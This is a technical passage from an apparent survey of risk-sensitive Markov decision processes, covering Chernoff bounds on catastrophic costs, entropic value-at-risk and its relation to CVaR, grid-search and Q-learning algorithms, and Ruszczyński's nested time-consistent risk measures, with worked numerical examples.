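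Capping single costs does not help when a disaster arrives in instalments. Suppose that the one-in-a-million event in the third test leads to 20 payments of 50. No payment exceeds the threshold of 100, so the cap has no effect and the bound is again 0.35. Capping the values in the recursion deals with this case too:

W(s) = min{ exp(βc), min over a of exp(βg(s, a)) Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) }.

Backward induction shows that P(X ≥ y) ≤ exp(−βy) W(s) for every y ≤ c, where X is the cost still to come from s under the action that attains the inner minimum. After the last step W = 1, and the bound is immediate. For an earlier state s, suppose the bound holds for the next states. If the current step costs g, then X reaches y only if the later cost reaches y − g, which is also at most c. The probability is therefore at most exp(−βy) times the inner expression. It is also at most 1, and 1 ≤ exp(−βy)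 exp(βc) because y ≤ c. The smaller of these two bounds gives the result for s.

Setting y = c at the start gives a valid certificate. In the example with instalments, the value after the rare event is exp(100β) instead of exp(1,000β), and the bound is again about one in a million. The memory problem remains because W still depends only on the state and the step. In the example where the agent had already spent 0 or 3, the capped recursion still gives 0.5.

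### Decay rates for long runs

In a long run, a natural threshold is an average cost per step. Let c = an, where n is the number of steps and a is above the long-run average cost. Under a fixed stationary policy, E[exp(βC)] grows like exp(nΛ(β)), where Λ(β) is the growth rate log λ from Howard and Matheson's eigenvalue. The Chernoff bound is then roughly exp(−n(βa − Λ(β))), and the best β gives the decay rate

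Λ*(a) = sup over β of { βa − Λ(β) }.

When the steps are independent and each costs 1 with probability p, as in the first test, the rate is a log(a/p) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − p)). *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* gives this formula for defaults in a large portfolio of independent loans. With p = 0.01 and a = 0.05, the rate is 0.0413, so the bound for 100 steps is exp(−4.13) ≈ 0.016, as found above.

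With the slow repair, the machine from the earlier example is broken a sixth of the time on average. For a = 0.5, the best β is log 1.8 and the eigenvalue is 1.2, so the decay rate is ½ log 1.8 − log 1.2, or 0.112 per step. Over 100 steps, exp(−nΛ*) is 0.000014.

A bound for a finite run needs a constant as well as the rate, and the eigenvector h supplies it. Since h divided by its smallest entry is at least 1 everywhere, the expected exponential cost from state s is at most λⁿ h(s)/min h. The broken state's entry in h is three times the working state's. The resulting bound on the probability of a catastrophic total cost is 0.000014 if the machine starts in the working state and 0.000043 if it starts broken. The true probability from the working state is about 0.000001.

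That constant depends on a through β. *Optimal Chernoff and Hoeffding Bounds for Finite State Markov Chains* (Moulos and Anantharam, 2019) proves a bound K exp(−nΛ*(a)) whose constant K depends only on the chain and its costs. The bound holds for every n, every starting distribution and every a above the average. It requires that every other state can move to one of the highest-cost states in one step, and that the highest-cost states can all reach one another without passing through other states. If every transition has positive probability, K is at most the largest ratio between two entries in the same column of the transition matrix.

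For the slow repair this ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the bound for 100 steps is 0.00007 from either state. This is looser than the eigenvector bound, but the same K works for every threshold. Earlier bounds had either a factor that grew polynomially with n or a constant that depended on a. For independent, identically distributed steps, K is 1, which gives Chernoff's original result.

The rate is the best possible, since the true probability decays at exactly this rate as n grows. For a fixed a, the probability is smaller than exp(−nΛ*(a)) by a factor of order 1/√n. Moulos and Anantharam explain why a bound with one constant for every a cannot include this factor. When a equals the average cost, the rate is zero and the probability tends to about one half, so a bound that shrinks with n would eventually fall below it.

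The eigenvector also describes how a bad run usually happens. Multiplying each transition probability by exp(βg(s)) h(s′)/(λh(s)) gives a new Markov chain, the tilted chain, whose average cost equals a. For the slow repair and a = 0.5, the tilted machine breaks with probability 0.25 instead of 0.1, and its repairs succeed with probability 0.25 instead of 0.5. Runs in which the machine is broken half the time therefore tend to combine more frequent breakdowns with slower repairs. The decay rate of 0.112 is the relative entropy per step between the tilted chain and the real one, which measures how unlikely the real chain is to behave like the tilted one. Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández note that this links risk-sensitive control to Donsker and Varadhan's general theory of large deviations.

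Exponential decay fails if something fixed at the start affects the whole run. Suppose that in the first test there is a 0.001 chance that the cost probability is 0.1 at every step instead of 0.01. Then, however long the run, the probability that the average cost exceeds 0.05 is about 0.001 or more. The survey of large deviations in finance analyses a milder version, in which the defaults on n loans share one random economic factor. If the factor has a loading of 0.5, the probability that all but about one of the loans default falls only like n⁻³.

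Decay rates are also hard to estimate from data, because E[exp(βC)] depends mostly on rare runs. In the capped version of the third test, 10,000 simulated runs have a 99% chance of containing no cost. The estimated expectation is then exactly 1, and at β = 0.2 the computed bound would be 2 × 10⁻⁹, far below the true probability. Moharrami and colleagues found a related difficulty when estimating Λ from a single long run. Their natural estimator updates each time the process returns to a reference state, but the noise in those updates can have infinite variance. They truncate the exponential term, raise the truncation level gradually as data accumulate, and prove that this version converges.

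### Policies that maximise the decay rate

A planner who cares about long runs can choose the policy with the highest decay rate. Choosing the policy and choosing β are both maximisations, so the planner can again do them in either order. For each β, the planner finds the policy with the lowest growth rate Λ(β), which is Howard and Matheson's long-run problem, and then picks the β that maximises βa − Λ(β).

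For the machine, the better of the two repairs depends on a.

| Average cost a to avoid | Decay rate, slow repair | Decay rate, fast repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0092 | 0.0080 |
| 0.3 | 0.0218 | 0.0230 |
| 0.5 | 0.1116 | 0.1509 |

The fast repair makes extreme averages less likely than the slow repair does, but it makes averages slightly above normal more likely. Over 100 steps from the working state, the bound on the probability of an average of 0.5 or more is 0.000014 with the slow repair and 0.0000003 with the fast repair. The constant in this bound comes from the eigenvector. Moulos and Anantharam's theorem does not apply, because under the fast repair a broken machine never stays broken.

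Research on long-term investment has shown that this two-step method finds the best possible rate, not just the best bound, when the catastrophe is wealth growing more slowly than a target. *Asymptotics of the probability minimizing a "down-side" risk* (2010) proved a duality between minimising the long-run probability of this event and a risk-sensitive control problem. *Downside risk minimization via a large deviations approach* (2012) extended the duality to a market in which investors cannot hedge every risk, and expressed the limiting rate as the same kind of transform of the risk-sensitive value as Λ*. *Long time asymptotics for optimal investment* (2014) describes the optimal strategy. For each target within a certain range, the strategy that is optimal for exponential or power utility at a matching risk parameter also minimises the long-run probability of missing the target.

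An insurance problem in the survey of large deviations in finance gives bounds from both sides. An insurer with reserve x collects premiums at a steady rate and pays random claims, and it can invest any amount in a stock. Ruin occurs if its wealth ever falls below zero. The survey proves that the lowest achievable ruin probability decays like exp(−θ*x), where θ* solves

E[exp(θY)] − 1 = pθ/ν + b²/(2σ²ν).

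Here Y is the size of a claim, ν is the number of claims per unit of time, p is the premium rate, and b and σ are the stock's average return and volatility.

The insurer attains this rate by holding the same amount of stock, b/(σ²θ*), at every level of wealth. The proof applies the Chernoff argument over time. Under this strategy the expected value of exp(−θ* × wealth) stays at exp(−θ*x) until ruin. At ruin the exponential is at least 1, so the ruin probability is at most exp(−θ*x). Under any other strategy the expected value stays the same or rises. If claims do not have too heavy a tail, this gives a lower bound on the ruin probability of the form K′ exp(−θ*x) for every strategy, including those that react to the whole history.

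For example, suppose that claims arrive once per unit of time on average, their sizes are exponentially distributed with mean 1, and the premium rate is 1.2. Without investment the exponent is 0.167, so with a reserve of 50 the ruin probability is at most 0.00024. With a stock that has b = 0.05 and σ = 0.2, the exponent rises to 0.246 and the insurer holds about 5.1 in stock. The ruin probability is then at most 0.0000045, and K′ is 0.75, so no strategy can bring it below 0.0000034.

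## Entropic value-at-risk as an upper bound on VaR and CVaR

The Chernoff bound gives an upper bound on the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold c. For entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), the planner instead fixes the tail level α and solves for the cost threshold. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* credits Ahmadi-Javid, who introduced EVaR in 2012, with finding the best approximation of VaR that exponential moments allow. No recursion computes EVaR directly, but a planner can minimise it by solving a series of entropic problems over the original states.

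### From a probability to a cost

For every β > 0, the Chernoff bound limits P(C ≥ z) to exp(−β(z − ERM(C; β))). Setting this equal to α and solving for z gives

z = ERM(C; β) + (1/β) log(1/α).

Each β gives a valid z, and the smallest is the most informative:

EVaR = inf over β > 0 of { ERM(C; β) + (1/β) log(1/α) }.

The first term rises with β and the second falls. If the EVaR at level α is below c, then P(C ≥ c) ≤ α. In the running example, the gamble's EVaR at α = 0.3 is 7.7, so the probability that its cost reaches 8 is at most 0.3.

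The EVaR is below c exactly when the best Chernoff bound at c is below α, so it gives no sharper a guarantee than that bound. Its advantage is that the planner chooses a tail level instead of β. If every cost doubles, the minimising β halves and the EVaR doubles, so switching from dollars to cents doesn't change the policy, as it can with a fixed β. Benyamine and colleagues accordingly list EVaR, but not ERM, as coherent.

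### Why EVaR is never below CVaR

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, θ + (1/α) E[max(C − θ, 0)], equals the CVaR when θ is the VaR. The second term is never negative, so VaR ≤ CVaR.

For the other inequality, start from exp(y) ≥ 1 + y with y = βx − 1. This gives max(x, 0) ≤ (1/β) exp(βx − 1) for every x. Substituting x = C − θ into the formula shows that, for every θ and every β > 0,

CVaR ≤ θ + (1/(αβ)) exp(−βθ − 1) E[exp(βC)].

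The right-hand side is smallest at θ = (1/β)(log(E[exp(βC)]/α) − 1). The second term is then 1/β, and the sum is ERM(C; β) + (1/β) log(1/α). Since CVaR is at most this quantity for every β, it is at most the EVaR.

The EVaR is at most the worst possible total cost, and equals it when that cost has probability at least α. At α = 0.5, the sure cost therefore has an EVaR of 5, the same as its CVaR. The gamble has a CVaR of 4 but an EVaR of 6.5. A planner who minimises EVaR as a substitute for CVaR chooses the sure cost, even though the gamble has a lower CVaR.

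*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) describes EVaR as the tightest upper bound on CVaR obtainable from exponential moments, which is accurate. *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (2025) calls it the tightest coherent upper bound on CVaR, which is wrong if taken literally, because CVaR is coherent and bounds itself.

### The worst mean within an entropy budget

EVaR also has a dual form, a worst-case average like the one for CVaR. An imagined adversary replaces the true distribution P of runs with another distribution Q to make the mean cost as high as possible. The limit on the adversary is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy, which is the average under Q of log(Q/P):

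EVaR = sup of E_Q[C] over all Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1/α).

One direction follows from Jensen's inequality. For any Q, log E_P[exp(βC)] is at least the Q-average of βC − log(Q/P), so

E_Q[C] ≤ ERM(C; β) + KL(Q‖P)/β.

No distribution Q with KL(Q‖P) at most log(1/α) gives the total cost C a mean above the EVaR. For a bounded cost, the mean equals the EVaR when Q multiplies each run's probability under P by a factor proportional to exp(βC), with β large enough that KL(Q‖P) reaches log(1/α). If the KL limit allows Q to put all its weight on the worst total, that Q attains the EVaR instead.

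The dual form gives a second proof that EVaR is at least as large as CVaR. CVaR's adversary may multiply the probability of any run by at most 1/α, so log(Q/P) and its average are at most log(1/α). EVaR's adversary can therefore choose any distribution that CVaR's can. For the gamble at α = 0.5, CVaR's adversary can raise the probability of paying 8 from 0.25 to 0.5, while EVaR's can raise it to 0.81.

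Since α fixes the KL radius, *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* uses the equivalence to treat the choice of α as a choice of how wrong the model might be. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that the dual of a static risk measure ranges over distributions of whole trajectories. For EVaR, the adversary has a single KL limit for the entire run and can concentrate its changes wherever they do the most damage, whereas in ordinary robust planning it picks transition probabilities state by state.

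### Solving for EVaR without a tower property

EVaR is coherent and law-invariant, but it is neither the mean nor the worst case, so Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem rules out time consistency. The running example shows a reversal at α = 0.95. From the start, EVaR is 3.17 for the gamble and 3.29 for the sure cost, so the agent plans to gamble. In the choice state, EVaR is 5.27 for the gamble and 5 for the sure cost, so an agent that recomputed its EVaR there would choose the sure cost instead.

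The planner avoids this problem by changing the order of two minimisations, as when choosing a policy by its Chernoff bound:

min over policies of EVaR = inf over β of { min over policies of ERM(C; β) + (1/β) log(1/α) }.

Minimising over β and over policies can be done in either order without changing the result. For each β, the problem of choosing a policy is an entropic MDP, which the recursion solves over the original states. If some β attains the infimum, the best policy for ERM at that β is also the best policy for EVaR. This policy therefore needs no record of past costs, and no policy with memory has a lower EVaR. An agent that keeps this β throughout the run has no reason to deviate from the policy.

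The remaining step is to optimize the quantity in braces, h(β), over β. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023) show in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* that h, like the lowest Chernoff bound, can have several local optima, so they evaluate it on a grid.

The two terms of h determine the grid spacing. Let L = log(1/α), and let β lie between neighbouring grid points b < b′. The best ERM at β is at least the best ERM at b, and L/β is at least L/b′, so h(b) exceeds h(β) by at most L/b − L/b′. To keep this error within δ, the planner spaces the values of 1/β evenly, δ/L apart. The grid can stop at β = L/δ, because L/β is less than δ beyond that point.

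Hau and colleagues start their grid at β = 8δ/Δ², where Δ is the range of the total cost. Hoeffding's lemma bounds the gap between ERM and the mean by βΔ²/8, so any smaller β could improve the result by at most δ. Their earlier *RASR* uses a much shorter grid that starts at about √(8L)/Δ. Leaving out the smaller values doesn't worsen the result, because a policy's EVaR objective falls as β increases until the tilted distribution has a KL divergence of L, and that divergence is at most β²Δ²/8.

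For the running example with α = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the range is 8, the shorter grid has five points, and the longer grid has 23.

| β | (1/β) log(1/α) | ERM, sure cost | ERM, gamble | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.277 | 2.5 | 3.30 | 4.02 | 5.80 |
| 0.347 | 2.0 | 3.47 | 4.50 | 5.47 |
| 0.462 | 1.5 | 3.70 | 5.16 | 5.20 |
| 0.693 | 1.0 | 4.04 | 6.02 | 5.04 |
| 1.386 | 0.5 | 4.50 | 7.00 | 5.00 |

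The sure cost wins in every row, and the last row gives the lowest total, 5.00, which matches the true optimum to two decimals.

### The discounted algorithm

With discounting, the entropic problem for each β uses the shrinking parameter βγᵗ at step t, so its solution changes from step to step. For infinite horizons, Hau and colleagues solve the first T steps with this recursion and then switch to the policy that minimises the expected cost. The loss in ERM is at most βγ²ᵀΔ²/8. The exponent is 2T because both the late costs and the agent's risk aversion are scaled by γᵀ. With γ = 0.9, costs between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, the bound falls below 0.01 at T = 31. Following an arbitrary policy after step T would require a horizon at least twice as long for the same accuracy.

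The result is a deterministic Markov policy that depends on the step number and whose EVaR is within δ of the best. The running time grows as S²A(log(1/δ)/δ)², for S states and A actions. Hau and colleagues note that one run of the recursion produces values for β, γβ, γ²β and so on, which a faster version could reuse.

They tested the method at α = 0.1 on five small problems, with 100 steps and 100,000 simulated runs each. It typically solved 20 to 50 entropic MDPs, which took one to six seconds. In one inventory problem, the EVaR of the reward (higher is better) was 67.4, against 40.6 for the policy that maximises expected reward. In a problem about swimming up a river, a variant that kept β fixed at every step scored 217, against 303 for the method itself. In a machine replacement problem, however, the expected-reward policy did slightly better, at −6.53 against −6.73, a gap that simulation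 noise or the tolerance δ may explain.

The EVaR policy also had a better CVaR than Chow and colleagues' CVaR method in that inventory problem, 76.6 against 55.1, but a worse one in a gambling problem, 7.87 against 8.27. These comparisons do not measure how far the EVaR policy falls short of the CVaR optimum, because Chow and colleagues' recursion can miss the best CVaR policy. Bäuerle and Ott's method would be the right comparison for that.

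### The total-cost algorithm

Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik use the same reduction for undiscounted totals in transient MDPs. In this setting the best ERM policy at each β is stationary, so their algorithm returns a stationary policy. They solve each ERM problem with the linear programme described earlier.

The ERM of the total may be infinite for large β, but the EVaR is always finite. Under transience, the chance of a very long run falls exponentially, so the ERM is finite for some small β, and one such β is enough to make the EVaR finite. In the earlier example of an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at each step and continues with probability 0.9, the best β at α = 0.01 is 0.0915 and the EVaR is 73. With δ = 1, the ERM is infinite at the 43 largest values of β in the grid, and the algorithm discards them.

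The lower end of the grid is harder to set because the total cost may have no upper limit, in which case the formula 8δ/Δ² gives zero. The algorithm needs a starting value β₀ that is small enough for the particular model.

Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik tested the method on a gambler's ruin game with a win probability of 0.68 and capital capped at 7. The gambler may bet any part of the capital or stop and keep it, and going broke carries a penalty of 1. They simulated 7,000 runs to compare the final capital under different tail levels.

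We can work out the effect of α in this game by hand, taking the cost to be the negative of the final capital. A bet of one unit multiplies the expected exponential cost by 0.68 exp(−β) + 0.32 exp(β), which is below 1 only if β is below log(0.68/0.32), or 0.754. Larger bets reduce the expected exponential cost only at even smaller β, so a gambler with β above 0.754 never bets. Suppose the starting capital is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 7. At α = 0.2 the minimising β is 2.4, and the gambler stops at once and keeps 4 on average. At α = 0.9 it is 0.14, and the gambler bets one unit at a time until reaching 7 or going broke. The gambler then goes broke in 12% of games but ends with 6.0 on average.

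### A wrong decomposition and its correction

Ni and Lai proposed a different recursion for EVaR in 2022, which updates a tail level from state to state by the same rule as Chow and colleagues' CVaR method. Hau and colleagues, in their paper on decompositions, prove that this recursion gives the wrong EVaR even for a fixed policy.

The counterexample has a single action, α = 0.75 and two equally likely states, which cost 1 and 0 after conversion to costs. Because a tail level cannot exceed 1, the adversary in the recursion can raise a state's probability from p to at most p/α, here 0.5/0.75. The recursion therefore returns 0.667, which is the CVaR. The true EVaR adversary is limited only by the KL budget log(1/0.75), about 0.288, and can raise the probability to 0.86, so the EVaR is 0.86.

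The correction uses the chain rule for relative entropy, by which the divergence of a whole run is the divergence at the first step plus the average divergence afterwards. The adversary changes the probability of each next state s from p(s) to ξ(s), and may choose the tail level ζ(s) there freely as long as the total divergence stays within the budget:

EVaR at α = sup over ξ and ζ of Σ ξ(s) · EVaR at ζ(s), given s,

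subject to KL(ξ‖p) + Σ ξ(s) log(1/ζ(s)) ≤ log(1/α).

In the counterexample, nothing random happens after the first step, so the adversary sets both levels to 1 and uses the entire budget on ξ.

Ni and Lai's recursion underestimates the EVaR, but for a fixed policy its value is still an upper bound on the CVaR. This is because EVaR is never smaller than CVaR, and replacing each EVaR in the recursion with CVaR gives Pflug and Pichler's correct formula for CVaR.

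Choosing actions inside either version of the recursion causes the same failure as in the CVaR method, and Hau and colleagues prove that even the corrected version can be suboptimal for planning. The grid over β avoids this problem because it doesn't use the dual form.

### Learning from samples

The algorithms so far need the transition probabilities. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, adapt Q-learning, which updates an estimate q(s, a) of the value of each action after every observed move. Let z be the surprise, meaning the observed cost plus the lowest estimate in the next state, minus q(s, a). Ordinary Q-learning changes the estimate in proportion to z. The entropic version, written for costs with step size η, uses

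q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + η (exp(βz) − 1).

The estimate converges to the value at which exp(βz) averages 1, where z is the surprise in cost. This condition is the entropic Bellman equation. Each surprise contributes exp(βz) − 1 to the update, so an unexpectedly high cost counts for more than an equally unexpected low one. At β = 0.5, a surprise of +4 contributes 6.39 and one of −4 contributes −0.86.

A single stream of samples updates the estimates for every β on the grid, and the algorithm picks the β with the best h. If a surprise falls outside a preset range, the algorithm treats the ERM at that β as infinite. Su and colleagues prove convergence to a stationary policy within δ of the best EVaR if the learner keeps trying every action in every state, the surprises stay within the range and β₀ is small enough. Without a model, they cannot prove that β₀ is small enough, so they estimate β₀ from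 the range of sampled totals.

On the gambler's ruin and cliff-walking problems, the learned EVaR at α = 0.2 matched the linear programme's after about 20,000 samples. Over 48,000 simulated runs of the cliff-walking problem, the policy for α = 0.2 earned between 0 and 2, with a mean of 1.92, while the policy for α = 0.6 had a mean of −0.074. The EVaR of a reward lies between its minimum and its mean, so at α = 0.6 it is at least 0 for the first policy and at most −0.074 for the second. The second policy therefore cannot be optimal at α = 0.6, although Su and colleagues present it as optimal.

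*Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) studies how much data a learner needs to find the best policy for one β. It attributes the difficulty to the exponential amplification of rewards, which depends on the largest total a single run can produce. This matters for the EVaR grid, whose largest β is L/δ. For α = 0.01 and a tolerance δ of 1% of the range, β times the range reaches 460, and exp(460) is far too large for any sample to average out.

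*EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* studies how to use samples from each of several options to find the one with the best EVaR, a simpler problem without states. It uses both the exponential-moment formula and the dual form.

Taking the lowest value over β also biases the estimate downward. As with the Chernoff bound, if the sample happens to contain no rare disasters, the estimate does not reflect them.

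### How close EVaR is to CVaR

Hau and colleagues, in their paper on discounted problems, say that EVaR approximates CVaR very closely in many settings, and they illustrate this with a sum of five normal rewards. They know of no systematic analysis of the error. For a normal cost, the ERM is the mean plus βσ²/2. The β that minimizes the EVaR bound is therefore √(2L)/σ, where L = ln(1/α), and the EVaR lies √(2L) standard deviations above the mean. At α = 0.01 this is 3.03 standard deviations, against 2.67 for CVaR.

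| Total cost, α = 0.01 | VaR | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, in standard deviations above the mean | 2.33 | 2.67 | 3.03 |
| 100 steps, each costing 1 with probability 0.01 | 4 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Cost of 1 per step, continuing with probability 0.9 | 44 | 53.7 | 73.0 |
| Cost of 1,000 with probability one in a million | 0 | 0.1 | 381 |

EVaR is a usable substitute for CVaR in the first two rows, where the total is made up of many small, independent costs. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* likewise suggests that the entropic proxies will be tighter when rewards take many different values. Exact tables become too large in the same problems.

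The last row is a rare disaster, for which the EVaR is about 3,800 times the CVaR. The adversary's budget is log 100, about 4.6, and raising the disaster's probability from one in a million to 0.38 uses all of it. The EVaR depends only weakly on the disaster's true probability. If the disaster were a thousand times rarer, the CVaR would fall to 0.0001 but the EVaR only to 249. For a cost with a power-law tail, the EVaR is infinite at every α below 1, even if the CVaR is finite.

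A planner who minimises EVaR with α = 0.01 would accept a sure cost of 380 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000. Under CVaR, the same planner would accept at most 0.1. Someone who fears catastrophe may want this much caution, but it is specific to EVaR and does not approximate what CVaR would recommend.

The gap also weakens the certificate. At α = 0.01, an EVaR of 381 does not guarantee that P(C ≥ 100) is at most 0.01, although the true probability is one in a million. Capping the cost at 100 reduces the EVaR to 38, which does guarantee it.

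## Ruszczyński's nested Markov risk measures

Minimising the CVaR or EVaR of the total cost takes either a record of past costs or a search over β, because neither measure has the tower property. In *Risk-averse dynamic programming for Markov decision processes*, Ruszczyński (2010) instead requires time consistency, works out which risk measures have it, and obtains a Bellman recursion over the original states. However, most of these measures are not law-invariant.

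### From time consistency to nesting

Suppose an agent incurs costs Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T, one per step. At step t, a conditional risk measure Rₜ assigns the remaining costs Zₜ, …, Z_T a number that may depend on everything that has happened so far. *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (Jiang and Powell, 2017) interprets this number as the certainty equivalent of the remaining costs. A dynamic risk measure is a family of conditional risk measures, one for each step.

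Ruszczyński's theorem assumes the following properties:

- Normalisation: Rₜ(0, …, 0) = 0.
- Monotonicity: a stream that is no higher at any step, in any outcome, has no higher risk.
- Translation: Rₜ(Zₜ, Zₜ₊₁, …, Z_T) = Zₜ + Rₜ(0, Zₜ₊₁, …, Z_T), so the current cost comes out of the measure.

The family is time-consistent if, for any two streams Z and W with Zₜ = Wₜ, the condition

Rₜ₊₁(Zₜ₊₁, …, Z_T) ≤ Rₜ₊₁(Wₜ₊₁, …, W_T) in every possible history

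implies Rₜ(Zₜ, …, Z_T) ≤ Rₜ(Wₜ, …, W_T).

The theorem states that every such family has the form

Rₜ(Zₜ, …, Z_T) = Zₜ + ρₜ(Rₜ₊₁(Zₜ₊₁, …, Z_T)),

where ρₜ is a one-step measure, which takes a cost known at step t + 1 and returns its risk at step t. With three costs, this unrolls to Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂ + ρ₂(Z₃)).

The proof replaces all costs after step t with a single cost X = Rₜ₊₁(Zₜ₊₁, …, Z_T), which the agent knows at step t + 1. The simpler stream costs Zₜ at step t, X at step t + 1 and nothing afterwards. At step t + 1, translation and normalisation give it a risk of X, the same as the original stream. Time consistency, applied in both directions, then makes the two risks equal at step t. By translation, the simpler stream's risk at step t is Zₜ plus the risk of a cost of X one step later, and ρₜ(X) is defined as this second term.

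Conversely, nesting any monotone one-step measures in this way produces a time-consistent family. If one stream is no riskier than another at step t + 1, then ρₜ preserves that order at step t. A planner can therefore start by choosing the one-step measures.

These properties allow a cost of 3 tomorrow to count differently from a cost of 3 today. For example, the one-step measure ρₜ(X) = γE[X] gives the ordinary discounted expectation. Most authors also require each ρₜ to be coherent, which implies that it leaves a cost already known at step t unchanged.

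### The Markov condition and the recursion

Time consistency alone does not produce a recursion over states, because ρₜ may depend on the whole history. For example, an agent could use CVaR at α = 0.5 until its first accident and at α = 0.1 afterwards. Its preferences would be time-consistent, but its best action in a given state would depend on whether an accident had happened. Chow and Pavone (2015) argue in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* that allowing this dependence on history has little practical value and makes the optimisation intractable.

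Ruszczyński's Markov condition removes the dependence on the past. The risk of the next step may depend only on the current state, the transition probabilities from that state under the chosen action, and the values of the next states. The tail level may still differ between states, so an agent can be more cautious near a cliff edge, as long as it does not matter how the agent got there. The lowest achievable risk then satisfies

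Vₜ(s) = min over a of { g(s, a) + ρ(Vₜ₊₁(s′)) },

where ρ applies to the random next state s′. Taking the minimum inside the recursion is valid because ρ is monotone, so a lower value at any next state never raises the risk now.

Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, prove that policies that use the history do no better than Markov policies. For a finite horizon, they require each one-step measure to be monotone, translation invariant and law invariant and to satisfy a mild continuity condition, but not to be coherent. They show that VaR satisfies the continuity condition. Applying VaR at each step therefore gives an exact recursion over the original states, whereas the recursion for the VaR of the total cost has to add a threshold or a tail level to the state.

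The running example with one-step CVaR at α = 0.5 gives these values:

| Policy | CVaR in the choice state | Nested CVaR from the start | CVaR of the total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure cost | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gamble | 8 | 8 | 4 |

The nested planner takes the sure cost and has no reason to change its mind later, while the planner who minimises the CVaR of the total plans to gamble. The two also switch to the gamble at different values of α. In the choice state, the gamble's CVaR is 4/α for α of at least 0.5, so the nested planner gambles only if α is above 0.8. The other planner plans to gamble for every α above 0.4, half that level, because only half of all runs reach the choice.

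A policy that is optimal from the start can be suboptimal later, even with a nested measure. Suppose that ending at once costs 20. Ending at once is then the worst half of outcomes at the start, so the nested value is 20 whatever the agent does in the choice state. Gambling is therefore optimal from the start, but an agent that reaches the choice state would rather take the sure cost. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, trace the problem to measures that are monotone but not strictly monotone, such as CVaR, which does not change when outcomes outside the tail improve. The recursion avoids the problem by choosing the best action in every state, including states that do not affect the value at the start.

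Nested risk is harder to handle as a constraint than as an objective. Chow and Pavone minimise an expected cost subject to a nested risk of at most r, and their recursion has to add r to the state. At each step the agent chooses an action and an allowance r′(s′) for each next state, such that the current risk cost plus ρ(r′(s′)) is at most r. In the running example with a limit of 5, the allowance at the choice state is at most 5, so the agent can take only the sure cost. With a limit of 8, it can take the gamble, which has the lower mean.

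### The same problem as a game against nature

A coherent one-step measure is a worst-case average. For each state and action there is a set U(s, a) of probability distributions over next states, and the recursion becomes

Vₜ(s) = min over a of { g(s, a) + max over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) Vₜ₊₁(s′) }.

This is the recursion of a robust MDP, in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a set of candidates. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives the sets for two common measures:

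| One-step measure | Distributions p that the adversary may choose |
|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | p(s′) ≤ P(s′ \| s, a)/α for every s′ |
| EVaR at level α | KL(p‖P) ≤ log(1/α) |

At each step the adversary chooses after seeing the agent's action, and its choice in one state never restricts its choice in another. Robust planners call sets of allowed choices with this structure sa-rectangular. Because the agent cannot react to the adversary's current move, this recursion avoids the error in Chow, Tamar and colleagues' method for the CVaR of the total cost.

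The game explains why the gamble has a value of 8 under the nested measure but 4 under the CVaR of the total. At α = 0.5, the nested adversary may double any transition probability at every step. It raises the chance of reaching the choice state from 1/2 to 1, and then does the same to the chance of losing the gamble, so the expected total is 8. For the CVaR of the total, the product of the adversary's multipliers along any path may not exceed 1/α. The adversary can therefore raise the probability of a total cost of 8 only from 0.25 to 0.5, which gives an expected total of 4. Because this limit applies to the whole run, the CVaR of the total cannot be computed by a recursion over the states alone.

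The definition of the nested value gives it no meaning for the run as a whole, but Bäuerle and Glauner use the equivalence to interpret it as the highest expected total cost the adversary can cause. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust MDPs, credits Osogami (2012) with an early equivalence of this kind for exponential utility.

Entropic risk is convex but not coherent, so its adversary faces a price in place of a fixed set:

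ERM(V; β) = max over p of { Σ p(s′) V(s′) − KL(p‖P)/β }.

By the chain rule, the penalties at each step add up to the penalty for the whole run, so nesting with a constant β and no discounting gives the ERM of the total cost, which is 5.33 for the gamble at β = 0.5.

### Infinite horizons

With a discount factor γ, the equation for an endless problem is

V(s) = min over a of { g(s, a) + γρ(V(s′)) }.

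The equation has exactly one solution when costs are bounded. Suppose two candidate value functions V and W differ by at most d in any state. Since V ≤ W + d, monotonicity and translation give ρ(V) ≤ ρ(W) + d, and the same holds with V and W exchanged. Applying the right-hand side of the equation to both functions therefore shrinks their largest difference to at most γd. Repeated application converges to the solution from any starting point, and a stationary policy attains it. Bäuerle and Glauner extend the result to unbounded costs, assuming coherence and bounds on how fast costs can grow.

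Value iteration applies the Bellman operator repeatedly. Policy iteration is harder than under expected cost, where evaluating a fixed policy means solving linear equations. Here the equations contain ρ, which generally makes them nonlinear, and for measures such as CVaR they have kinks. In the 2009 preprint of the paper, Ruszczyński proves that risk-averse policy iteration converges. He also proposes a version of Newton's method for the evaluation step and proves that it converges.

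For a coherent measure, the planner takes a Newton step by finding the adversary's best distributions for the current values, holding them fixed, and solving the resulting linear equations. The planner repeats this step until the distributions stop changing.

Take the machine that breaks with probability 0.1 and costs 1 per step while broken. The slow repair works half the time, and the fast repair costs 2 and always works. Let γ = 0.9 and use one-step CVaR at α = 0.5.

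| Criterion and repair | Value when working | Value when broken |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, slow | 1.41 | 2.97 |
| Expected cost, fast | 1.65 | 3.49 |
| Nested CVaR, slow | 6.43 | 10 |
| Nested CVaR, fast | 3.05 | 4.75 |

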